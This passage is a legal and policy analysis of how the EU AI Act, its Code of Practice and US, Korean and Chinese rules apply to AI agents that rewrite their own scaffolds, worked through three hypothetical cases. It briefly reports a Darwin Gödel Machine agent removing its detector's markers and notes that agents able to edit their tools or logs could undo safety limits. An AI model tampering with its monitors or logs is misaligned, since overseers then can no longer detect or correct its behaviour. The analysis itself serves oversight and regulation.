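The most direct reference to self-improvement is in the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. The preface warns that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control. An appendix covers managing the risks of agents. The framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to the law professor Wen Yuheng in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

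China also has binding measures that affect some agents, but they regulate services that imitate people for sustained emotional interaction. Before the measures took effect in July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would disable custom agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). The measures exclude workplace assistants, so they would not normally cover a self-improving coding agent.

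### The three cases outside the EU

| Law or policy | Case A: developer's internal agents | Case B: start-up renting a model | Case C: group using an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Covered if the model passed 10^26 FLOP; internal-use duties also require revenue above $500 million | Start-up not covered; the model's developer is if the model passed 10^26 FLOP | Not covered |
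| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, if the company develops, deploys or operates the model in New York | As in California | Not covered |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Possibly covered if the system meets every criterion and affects the Korean market | Unclear for high-performance duties; high-impact duties depend on use | Below the compute threshold; high-impact duties depend on use |
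| China, 2026 agent policy | Mostly self-regulation for office work | Depends on the sector | Depends on the sector |

**Case A** depends first on the size of the training run. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is well above the EU's threshold but outside both American laws. Above 10^26 FLOP, those laws apply even if the company never releases the model. The New York law covers models that a company develops or operates in the state, as well as those it makes available there, so it would include purely internal agents. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the law more narrowly, as applying to developers that make their models available in the state.

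In **Case B**, the start-up has no duties under the American laws, but the developer's duties partly cover what the start-up does. The developer has to consider foreseeable catastrophic risks from deploying its model, and deployment includes letting others combine it with their own software. If the start-up's agent caused a critical safety incident, the developer would have to report the incident after discovering it. The start-up would not have to tell the developer, although both states let members of the public report incidents.

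**Case C** falls furthest outside these laws. The group did not train its model, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or 6% of the American threshold. A New York university doing academic research would also be specifically exempt, whatever the size of its model.

California's legislature anticipated part of this problem in SB 53, which states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend, by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider how simple a definition is, whether developers can tell in advance if it covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Training compute does well on all three criteria, while a test based on what an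 agent might become after rewriting its scaffold would do badly.

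## Which EU duties on model providers already cover scaffolds and tools?

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a systemic-risk model has to test it with realistic scaffolds and tools. If a later change in either undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, the provider has to reassess them. Rewriting a scaffold probably doesn't add to the model's training-compute total, but it can still create duties for a provider whose model is already over the compute threshold. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code that applies only to model providers.

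### The law and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act sets the binding duties for systemic-risk models, such as evaluating the model and reducing its risks, in general terms. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the EU published in July 2025, turns them into specific steps. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues divide the safety chapter into ten commitments, each made up of numbered measures, followed by a glossary and four appendices.

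The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects such a company to explain how its own measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. The company may also get more requests for information, including about changes to its models. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that reject it, although the Commission cannot enforce its individual provisions against them. Signing does not prove compliance, but the Commission will mainly check whether signatories follow the Code and may reduce their fines if they do.

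Providers have a later deadline, August 2027, for making models that were on the EU market before August 2025 comply with the Act. Until then, building a much better scaffold around one of these models may create no duty that the Commission can enforce.

### Why new tools do not make a new model

The Commission's guidelines treat a model as the same model throughout its lifecycle. The lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run and includes all later development by the provider or on its behalf, before and after release. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks continuously during that time, including after release.

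The Code's glossary applies the same idea to tools. One model can have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools", and a risk assessment must cover all the versions that together create the systemic risk. If a provider sells the same weights as a plain chatbot and as a coding agent with a command line and web access, these are two versions of one model under the Code, and the provider cannot assess only the chatbot.

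The Code places duties only on the model's provider, but the provider has to consider the systems in which people will use the model. The chapter's introduction limits the chapter to providers of systemic-risk models "and not AI systems". The same passage calls for risk assessments to include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the system's architecture, the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs.

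The glossary doesn't make compute spent searching for better tools count as training compute, even though it treats a version with new tools as part of the model. Its definitions apply only within the safety chapter, and the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict.

### When a provider has to test

Providers must carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. Measure 1.2 also requires lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at "trigger points" that the provider chooses and justifies in its safety framework.

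A trigger point can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. Affordances are what a model's setting allows it to do. They include the tools and computing power it can use and how closely people supervise it. For example, a provider could decide to retest whenever its agents gain a new type of tool or use twice as much inference compute per task.

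The Code gives these triggers only as examples. A provider that relied on training compute alone would never test when an agent improved only its scaffold, because the weights stay fixed. The provider would have trouble justifying that choice to the AI Office if its own agents were writing new tools.

### Testing with a realistic scaffold

An evaluation that uses a poor scaffold can make a model look safer than it is. Model elicitation addresses this by improving the model's performance during a test to estimate the best it can do. Appendix 3.2 of the Code mentions doing this by adjusting the scaffold, tools, prompts and inference compute, and by fine-tuning.

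Samwald and colleagues set two minimum standards for testing. Testers must match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and they must test it under the conditions in which it is expected to be used, for instance with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Expected use includes any integration into an AI system that the provider is planning or considering, as well as known integrations of similar models, unless the provider can rule out similar use of its own model.

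The choice of scaffold can decide the outcome of a risk assessment. For each of the main risks, a provider must set measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. Suppose it sets a tier at 40% on a test of hacking skills, and its model's score varies with the scaffold as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did on SWE-bench. The model would score 19.0% in the Darwin Gödel Machine's original scaffold and 59.5% in the evolved one. If customers already used scaffolds as good as the evolved one, a test in the original would not meet the Code's standard.

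It is less clear whether a provider must run a self-rewriting loop in its tests. The Code requires elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art, which it defines as the forefront of relevant research. Several teams have published such loops, and running one costs little compared with training a model of this size. But a provider with a strong human-built scaffold could reasonably argue that a loop would add little, as the published results suggest. The case for running one is stronger for tasks that don't yet have a good scaffold.

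Tests can't include scaffolds that agents will write later, so Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin for later improvements and for abilities the tests missed. If the model in the example scored 30% and the provider expected better scaffolds to add up to 15 points, the provider should treat the 40% tier as within reach. The Code gives no formula for the margin, so another provider could allow only five points on the same evidence.

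### When a better scaffold requires a new report

Before release, a signatory must normally give the AI Office a Model Report that explains why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

Under Measure 7.6, the provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its explanation. One example in the Code is a material change in the model's capabilities, affordances or propensities (such as a tendency to deceive). The change can come from further training, "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". Another is a material change in how people use the model or build it into AI systems.

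These examples cover most of what agents do when they rewrite their scaffolds. A new tool changes the model's affordances. A control loop that generates several solutions and picks the best uses more inference compute. Better prompts are not among the Code's examples here, but the list is open-ended, so they could count if they made a large enough difference.

The argument that a new scaffold leaves the model unchanged is much weaker under Measure 7.6 than under the compute thresholds, because the measure expressly includes changes that do not alter the weights.

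However, a provider must update its report when a change undermines its explanation, and a large improvement does not always do that. If the provider tested with a strong scaffold and allowed a wide margin, an agent's score could rise a long way without requiring an update. A small improvement on a dangerous task might require one if the model was just below a risk tier.

The deadline depends on the type of change. A provider that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment and report before putting the changed model on the market. This rule arguably covers selling an agent with much better tools, because the glossary counts versions with different tools as versions of the model. In other cases, the provider has "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem. The Code suggests that testers need at least 20 business days for most risks, and a self-improving agent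 could rewrite its scaffold many times before they finish.

Providers must also update the reports for their most capable models on the market at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, and here the Code does not add the word "materially". The six-monthly report should therefore include the total effect of changes that might each seem minor, such as thirty scaffold rewrites that each add one point and together raise a score from 20% to 50%. A provider can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as at least about as safe as one it has already assessed.

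Several other measures require providers to monitor or record parts of the scaffold:

| Provision | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Measure 3.5 | Monitor the model after release, including inside any AI systems that the provider itself supplies or uses |
| Measure 7.1 | Report the model's system prompt, its different versions, and its past and expected uses, including in developing other models |
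| Measure 7.3 | Report its assumptions about how others will build the model into systems, how it elicited the model's abilities in tests, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months |
| Measure 10.1 | Keep a detailed description of how the software components around the model work together, as far as the provider knows |

### Self-improvement as a named risk

Appendix 1 of the Code lists capabilities that could be sources of systemic risk, including a model's ability to "self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment", to automate AI research and to use tools. A model that rewrites its scaffold is clearly modifying its own implementation environment.

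The appendix also names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The Code lists a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" as one possible cause. The word "systems" covers an agent that rewrites its scaffold, because the agent is improving an AI system even though its weights stay fixed. A provider therefore cannot leave scaffold-only self-improvement out of its assessment just because the model has not changed.

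The provider can still conclude that the risk is acceptable. The Code does not prohibit agents from rewriting their scaffolds or limit how much they may improve.

### Who decides what is material?

The Code relies heavily on the provider's judgement. The provider chooses the trigger points, risk tiers and safety margin, and is the first to decide whether a change is material. No measure sets a numerical threshold, such as a ten-point rise on a named benchmark, that automatically requires a new assessment.

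Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that compliance still depends partly on providers' own criteria. In this view, providers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, but they do not have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible while leaving them to providers.

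The criticism is fair about the standards but goes too far on disclosure, at least for signatories. Signatories must tell the AI Office how they elicited a model's abilities and why they consider its risks acceptable. They must also give the office their records of key decisions on request. The public sees much less, since providers publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

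The AI Office can also check a provider's answers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Office demand access to the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure when it evaluates a model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model. It can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have. Evaluators could therefore run a model in a stronger scaffold than the provider used and see whether the original results still hold. These powers apply to providers of general-purpose models, so they do not cover a company that only builds agents.

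A provider's foresight is also limited. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. Self-rewriting agents probably widen them further, since even the company that builds one may not know which tools it will have next week.

A provider can foresee that some customers will run self-rewriting loops, because researchers have published the methods and results. It could still argue that nobody can foresee a tool that an agent has not yet written. Treating such tools as foreseeable fits the Code better, because the Code calls for an interpretation that serves its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk and keeps it relevant as the technology changes. A provider that accepted this reading would still have to estimate how much such agents could improve, and it could easily be wrong.

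### Designating a model below the threshold

All these duties apply only to providers of systemic-risk models. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP normally counts as one only if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office.

The Act, as reproduced in *CHAPTER V* on the website of the Nordic law firm Hannes Snellman, requires an overall assessment of whether a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models covered by the compute threshold. Annex XIII lists the criteria, such as the quality and size of the training data and the number of users. Its point (e) includes autonomy and tools, and the European Commission accepts that these can be decisive. Designation therefore allows a scaffold to affect whether the law treats a model as a systemic risk, which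 the compute count almost certainly does not.

The standard is high, however, because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, and under the Commission's guidelines the standard rises as the technology improves. An old model that a scaffold brought up to last year's best results would probably not meet it. The Commission also designates models rather than individual agents, so one unusually good agent might be weak evidence if the same model did poorly in other scaffolds.

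The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons.

The Commission has had this power since August 2025 but does not appear to have designated any model. The Act, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, requires it to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A designation should therefore normally become public, so a report of one that cites neither the list nor a Commission decision deserves caution.

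The Commission can still use the existing criteria in Annex XIII, but in February 2026 it gave further rules on them a low priority, which suggests that it is in no hurry.

Designation could become more important if the compute threshold rises. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety chapter was designed for only about 5 to 15 providers, while estimates suggest that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. If the Commission raised the threshold, it would have to designate any model below the new figure that it still considered dangerous because of the model's autonomy or tools.

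### The three cases under the Code

**Case A**, the developer with self-rewriting internal agents, must follow most of these measures if it also sells the model in the EU and has signed the Code. It must monitor the model inside its own agents and report how it uses the model to develop other models. If the agents' new tools undermine its earlier explanation of the risks, it must update the Model Report.

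This developer controls the scaffold and has the logs, so it could hardly claim not to know about the changes. But it does not have to finish a new assessment before using the improved agents, as long as they stay inside the company. If the developer has never released the model, it may have no Model Report to update, and the law on purely internal use is less certain.

In **Case B**, the Code places no duties on the start-up that rents the model, because the start-up is not the model's provider. The developer must test the model with scaffolds like the start-up's if it knows about them, or if it knows that people use similar models in the same way and cannot rule out that its own model is used that way too. The developer might notice the start-up's scaffold if a series of new tools suddenly appears in the start-up's API requests, but the Code does not require the start-up to share its source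 code or test results.

Suppose the start-up's agent becomes twice as good at finding security flaws. The developer may have to update its Model Report once it has reasonable grounds to believe that this improvement undermines the report's explanation, but it might not find out for months. Its contracts could require customers to report such changes. The Code mentions information-sharing agreements but does not make them compulsory. The start-up's own duties would have to come from the rules for AI systems.

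These duties do not cover **Case C**, the group with the downloaded open-weight model. The model is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so unless it meets the Act's capability test in some other way, its original developer does not have to test it in strong scaffolds or write a Model Report. There is therefore no report to update when the group improves its agent.

The Commission could change this by designating the model, but it would need evidence that the model matched the most advanced ones. A rise from 20% to 50% on a coding test would not be enough when other open-weight models already solve nearly all the tasks on a similar test.

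Even then, the new duties would fall on the model's original developer, which would lose its open-source exemptions and have to assess how people might use the model in agents. The developer could watch public code repositories and forums for signs of self-improving scaffolds, but it could not see the group's private work or take back the weights the group had downloaded. The group would still have no duties under the Code.

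## Could the EU's rules for AI systems cover a self-improving agent?

The EU AI Act's rules for AI systems could cover a self-improving agent, but the most demanding duties apply only if its provider intends it for a use the Act treats as high-risk. Those uses include recruitment but not writing software or doing AI research, so most of the self-improving agents researchers have built so far would face few duties. The high-risk rules can apply as strictly to a rewritten scaffold as to retrained weights, but they do not take effect until December 2027 at the earliest.

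### How a system becomes high-risk

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be classified as high-risk in two ways. The first applies if the system is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU product-safety law requires an outside body to assess that product. The second is through Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

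Classification under Annex III depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call this purpose "the only relevant determinant". Having a person approve the system's decisions or making the system more capable does not change its category.

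A provider can exempt a system with a listed use if, for example, the system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The provider must document its reasons and register the system. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, so an agent that ranks job applicants by their personal details would not qualify.

### Coding and AI research are not on the list

None of the uses listed in Annex III covers writing software or conducting AI research. Nannini and colleagues consider research agents lower risk unless their results feed into high-risk decisions. An agent that runs computer systems can be high-risk if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as an electricity network. But the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed that category. Under its recitals, a system has no safety function if it only automates work or optimises performance,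 and most agents that run computer systems do only that.

The Omnibus also moved machinery to a different part of the Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that, as a result, machinery law will be the main source of rules for AI in machines. A factory robot that rewrote its own control software would therefore mostly fall outside the Act's high-risk duties.

The Commission can add uses to Annex III through a delegated act, but Article 7 allows this only within the eight existing areas. Adding AI research as a new area would require the EU's lawmakers to amend the Act.

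### General-purpose agents

Many agents have no single purpose, and the European Commission proposes a strict approach to them in its draft guidelines. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising promotes them.

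A change to an agent's scaffold could affect whether the agent counts as high-risk. Suppose a general office agent could not read a folder of CVs until it wrote itself a tool for doing so. It could then rank applicants, and a provider that had never excluded recruitment would find it harder to argue that its agent was not high-risk. A provider that clearly limited its agent to software development would avoid this problem, however capable the agent became.

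The draft would also treat agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system, so a provider could not avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published this version for consultation, so the final text may differ.

An agent that takes up a high-risk use by itself is harder to classify. For example, a coding agent might start assigning work to human programmers according to their past error rates. The Act lists allocating tasks based on individual behaviour as a high-risk employment use, but nobody chose that use for the agent. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, argues that the Act is poorly suited to purposes that emerge from an agent's own behaviour, and asks the Commission to clarify who is responsible for them.

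### What the high-risk duties would require

The provider of a high-risk agent would have to meet several requirements that bear on self-rewriting:

| Requirement | What it would mean for a self-rewriting agent |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The provider must assess the risks of rewriting, including foreseeable misuse, and keep reassessing them |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | The provider must describe the agent, including any changes planned in advance, and keep the description up to date |
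| Logging (Article 12) | The agent must automatically record events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People must be able to understand the agent's limits, monitor it and stop it |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | The provider must state the agent's accuracy in its instructions, so a rewrite could make the figure wrong |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | The agent must resist attempts by outsiders to exploit its weaknesses and change its behaviour |

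These duties would make it hard to leave a self-rewriting agent unsupervised, though they would not ban self-rewriting. Nannini and colleagues argue that an instruction in a prompt not to delete files is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. The provider should instead give the agent only tools that cannot delete files. An agent that can edit its own tools could undo that protection, so the provider would need to keep the limits in code that the agent cannot change.

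Logging has the same weakness. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed its detector's markers showed that a provider cannot rely on a log its agent can edit. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policy settings, and comparing its behaviour with that of the version the provider originally assessed. Otherwise, the provider cannot tell ordinary variation from a lasting change.

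The human oversight needed would depend on what the agent does with its new code. A reviewer can restore the previous version of the ranking tool, but cannot easily take back rejection emails the agent has already sent. Nannini and colleagues conclude that people must be able to intervene before the agent takes actions that are hard to reverse and carry unacceptable risks.

### Harmonised standards

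Most providers will probably rely on harmonised standards for the details. These are European technical standards. Once the EU has cited them in its Official Journal, a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing standards for the AI Act on subjects such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.

The draft standards had fallen behind schedule. In early 2026 most were still confidential working documents, with completion planned for the end of the year. Nannini and colleagues expect the risk-management standard to take an agent's autonomy into account and the cybersecurity standard to cover an agent's permissions. They also cite a warning from The Future Society, a think tank, that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Part of the difficulty is scientific. A standard can require providers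 to detect drift in an agent's behaviour, but researchers do not yet have reliable ways to measure it.

### When a change needs a new assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider does this itself. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

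Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition does not mention training, compute or weights. Schnurr lists new agent scaffolding and "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities", alongside fine-tuning, among the changes that could affect compliance. An agent that improves itself only by changing its scaffolding can therefore trigger this rule, even though those changes almost certainly add nothing to a training-compute total.

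Article 43(4) exempts systems that "continue to learn" after release if the provider determined the changes to the system and its performance in advance and documented them. The Act does not make clear whether rewriting a scaffold counts as learning, a term Nannini and colleagues use mainly for updates to a model's weights. This may not matter much, because Article 3(23) already excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned.

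It is hard to say how precise the plan must be. Nannini and colleagues consider choosing from a documented set of tools to be normal operation if the provider tested and assessed that behaviour. But a provider might foresee that its agent will write new tools and still not know what any of them will do.

### A recruitment agent that rewrites its ranking tool

Suppose a company sells an agent that reads CVs and ranks applicants for shop jobs. This is a high-risk use. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a tool that materially influences hiring can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. Each night the agent rewrites its ranking tool, tests the new version on old applications and puts it into use by morning, all without changing the weights of the underlying model.

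In its original assessment, the company allowed the agent to change how the tool reads CVs and how much each job requirement counts. It also set limits. Each version must agree with expert rankings at least 85% of the time, and the shares of men and women on its shortlists must differ by no more than 5 percentage points. The figures are invented, but they show how the rule would apply:

| Overnight change | Agreement with experts | Gap between men and women | New assessment due? |
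|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes an error in reading two-column CVs | 88% | 2 points | No. The change is planned and within the limits |
| Gives more credit for relevant certificates | 90% | 3 points | No. Without the plan, probably yes, because it changes how the agent judges people |
| Gives more credit for unbroken employment | 91% | 9 points | Yes. The tool is more accurate, but the gap exceeds the limit |
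| Searches for applicants on social media | 93% | 3 points | Yes. The plan does not cover this source of data |
| Starts ranking current staff for promotion | Not tested | Not tested | Yes. The agent has a new purpose |

The company therefore needs a new assessment only when it puts into use a version that falls outside the plan and either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. This applies even if the new version scores higher. The third and fourth versions agree with the experts more often than the earlier ones, but both need a new assessment.

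The company could try to avoid this by writing a plan that lets the agent change anything that improves its rankings. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the initial assessment. But a plan this open should not qualify for the exemption, because the company would not have determined the changes or their effects in advance. A plan with fixed tests and firm limits is much more likely to qualify.

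The company would probably have to stop new versions from going live automatically. The agent could still rewrite the tool overnight, but a separate program would reject any version outside the limits, and a person would review anything the plan did not cover. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, does not require a company to repeat tests on parts that a modification leaves unaffected. That would reduce the work of reassessment, though not enough to do it every night. Since the company assesses its own agent, a careless company could approve a risky change, which might stay in use until an authority investigated.

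Small changes can also add up. If the gap between men and women grew by a tenth of a point each night, no single rewrite would look important, but the gap would grow by 3 points in a month. A fixed limit catches this because the provider compares every version with the same standard. If the plan has no such limit, the Act does not clearly require the provider to add the changes together. For this reason, Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could consider periodic checks while leaving routine updates alone. CERRE, the think tank that published Schnurr's paper, received support or input for the project from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which could all benefit from a lenient rule on updates.

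### Rules that apply to every system

Some of the Act's rules apply whether or not an agent is high-risk. Article 5 bans practices including harmful manipulation and exploiting people's vulnerabilities. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office considers these two bans particularly relevant to agents. Article 50 requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark synthetic content so that software can detect it.

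These rules cover what an agent does to people and barely address how capable it may become. If an agent rewrote its own code, the change would matter only if it made the agent break one of the rules, for example by removing the code that marks synthetic images.

A new ban that applies from 2 December 2026 comes closer to regulating scaffolds. It covers AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider can break the ban without intending such images if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. The European Union includes prompt guardrails and content filters among those measures, and both can be part of a scaffold. An image agent that rewrote its own filter could therefore put its provider in breach, but only if the harm involved this kind of material.

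Outside the AI Act, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers standalone software, which can include a coding agent. It has its own rule on substantial modifications, but its requirements concern cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues conclude that no EU law requires a purely digital agent outside the high-risk category to be safe in a general sense before it goes on sale.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

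The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules because the standards and national arrangements for assessment were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for the product-safety route. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems follows the same timetable.

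Under Article 111(2) of the EU AI Act, most high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date need to comply only if their design later changes significantly. An agent that rewrites itself could lose this exemption by making such a change to its own design. Its provider would therefore have a reason to keep records of the original design, and perhaps to switch off the rewriting.

The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that come from the same company or group as their underlying model. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75* has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems from law enforcement, border authorities and financial institutions. Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision must report serious incidents to it. If an outside body must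 assess such a system before release, the AI Office is also responsible for that assessment.

This change matters for agents because a single regulator can now examine both the model and the scaffold when one company develops both, as with several of the best-known agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The developer cannot refer the regulator to another authority for questions about either part. But the change concerns who enforces the rules and adds no new duties for coding agents.

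### Do rules for stable products fit agents that change?

The Act's idea of substantial modification comes from EU product-safety law, which regulators developed for things like machines and medical devices. Under the Blue Guide, the test for a software update is whether it changes the product in a way the original risk assessment did not cover, whether it increases the risk, and whether the company supplies the changed product. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent whose behaviour shifts gradually does not fit this test, because there may be no single update to assess and no new sale. They call this the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

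They nevertheless think the high-risk rules clearly bar a provider from putting an agent on the EU market if it cannot trace how the agent's behaviour has drifted, because it then cannot show that the agent still meets the requirements. In April 2026 they described this as current law, but since the Omnibus it is better understood as the position from December 2027.

Gardhouse and colleagues are more critical, arguing that accuracy, consistency and robustness are poor measures of how an agent performs over a long series of actions. One of their examples is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. If an agent's results differ this much between two offices, a customer may learn little from an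 accuracy figure measured before release, even if the agent never rewrites its scaffold.

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection. Regulation usually holds people responsible on the assumption that they can foresee and control risks. With an agent, the user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means, and each company that supplies its parts knows only some of the risks. Reed and colleagues want regulators to consider what each company in the chain contributed, knew and could have prevented, but they do not conclude that users should escape responsibility.

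Schnurr is more optimistic, at least about systems with a clear purpose, and suggests that examples, performance thresholds and lists of typical changes could make the rule on substantial modification workable. The rule is harder to apply to general-purpose agents, because many have never had a conformity assessment to compare a later version against.

The recruitment example supports Schnurr on agents with a narrow purpose. The rule can work without identifying a single moment of change if the provider sets limits and tests every version against them. It could also encourage better engineering, because a provider that keeps the rewriting within tested limits avoids repeated assessments. The critics have a stronger case where an agent does many different jobs, or where no good test exists, since a provider cannot set a meaningful limit on something it cannot measure.

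For self-improvement, though, the dispute over how well the rules fit matters less than which systems they cover. Even perfectly designed rules on substantial modification would not apply to a coding agent that is not high-risk.

### Case B: the start-up that rents a model

The start-up in **Case B** is the provider of its agent, so its duties depend on how it markets the product. If it sells the agent only for software development, and says so consistently, it must meet the transparency duties and respect the bans. The agent can then rewrite its tools any number of times without triggering an assessment under the AI Act.

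If the start-up sells the same agent as an assistant for any kind of office work, the draft guidelines could make the agent high-risk, because the start-up has not excluded uses such as recruitment. From December 2027, the start-up would need a conformity assessment and a plan for how the agent rewrites itself. It would also need to track the versions running on customers' computers, which may differ from one another after a week of use.

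A customer could also change the agent's purpose. If an employer set up the coding agent to rank job applicants, Article 25 would make the employer the provider of a high-risk system. The start-up would have to give the employer information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Schnurr notes that the Act does not appear to require the customer to tell the original provider about such a change, so the start-up might not know that it had to help.

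The Act is less clear when the agent makes the change itself. Article 25 covers modifications by a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party, and an agent is none of these. Holding the start-up responsible would usually make sense, because it designed the rewriting process and chose its limits. The case for doing so is weaker if a customer removed those limits or gave the agent new goals.

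The start-up also depends on a model that it does not control. If the model's developer replaces it with a newer version, a high-risk agent might need a new assessment even though its scaffold is the same. If the national authority supervising the start-up could not get the model information it needed to investigate a high-risk agent, it could ask the AI Office, which would have to supply what the Office considered relevant within 30 days. The ordinary coding agent would not face a high-risk investigation.

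## Does EU law apply to agents that a developer uses only internally?

The EU AI Act probably applies to many agents that a developer uses only internally, but the law is unsettled if the developer has never released the underlying model. A developer that already sells the model in the EU has duties for it, and putting the model in a private scaffold does not remove them. For an unreleased model, whether the Act applies depends mainly on what "placing on the market" means and on two research exemptions.

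The answer to this question decides most of Case A, in which a developer's agents rewrite their own scaffolds inside the company. The developer can use such agents for its AI research without selling them, and it may have its best models long before customers do. Pistillo notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. California's SB 53 expressly covers internal use, but the EU AI Act has no equivalent provision.

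### Placing on the market and putting into service

Most duties under the Act begin when a company places a system or general-purpose model on the market, or puts a system into service. Placing on the market means making the system or model available in the EU for the first time. Under Article 3(10), the company must supply it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not it charges for it. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union".

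A company that gives a new agent to its engineers in Dublin has arguably put a system into service, even if it never sells the agent. If only engineers in California use the agent, the company probably has not. Many of the largest developers are American, so where their staff work could matter as much as whether the agent is for sale. Pistillo says it is unclear how courts will interpret the phrase "in the Union".

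Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act covers companies that place systems on the market or put them into service, but it covers providers of general-purpose models only when they place those models on the market. Most of the dispute comes from this difference. The duties that matter in Case A are those on systemic-risk models, because an agent that does AI research is not normally a high-risk system and few duties apply to the agent itself.

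### A released model in a private scaffold

Many internal agents run on models that the developer already sells, and for those the dispute hardly matters:

| Model inside the internal agent | Do the duties on models apply? |
|---|---|
| Already on the EU market | Yes, even if the scaffold is private |
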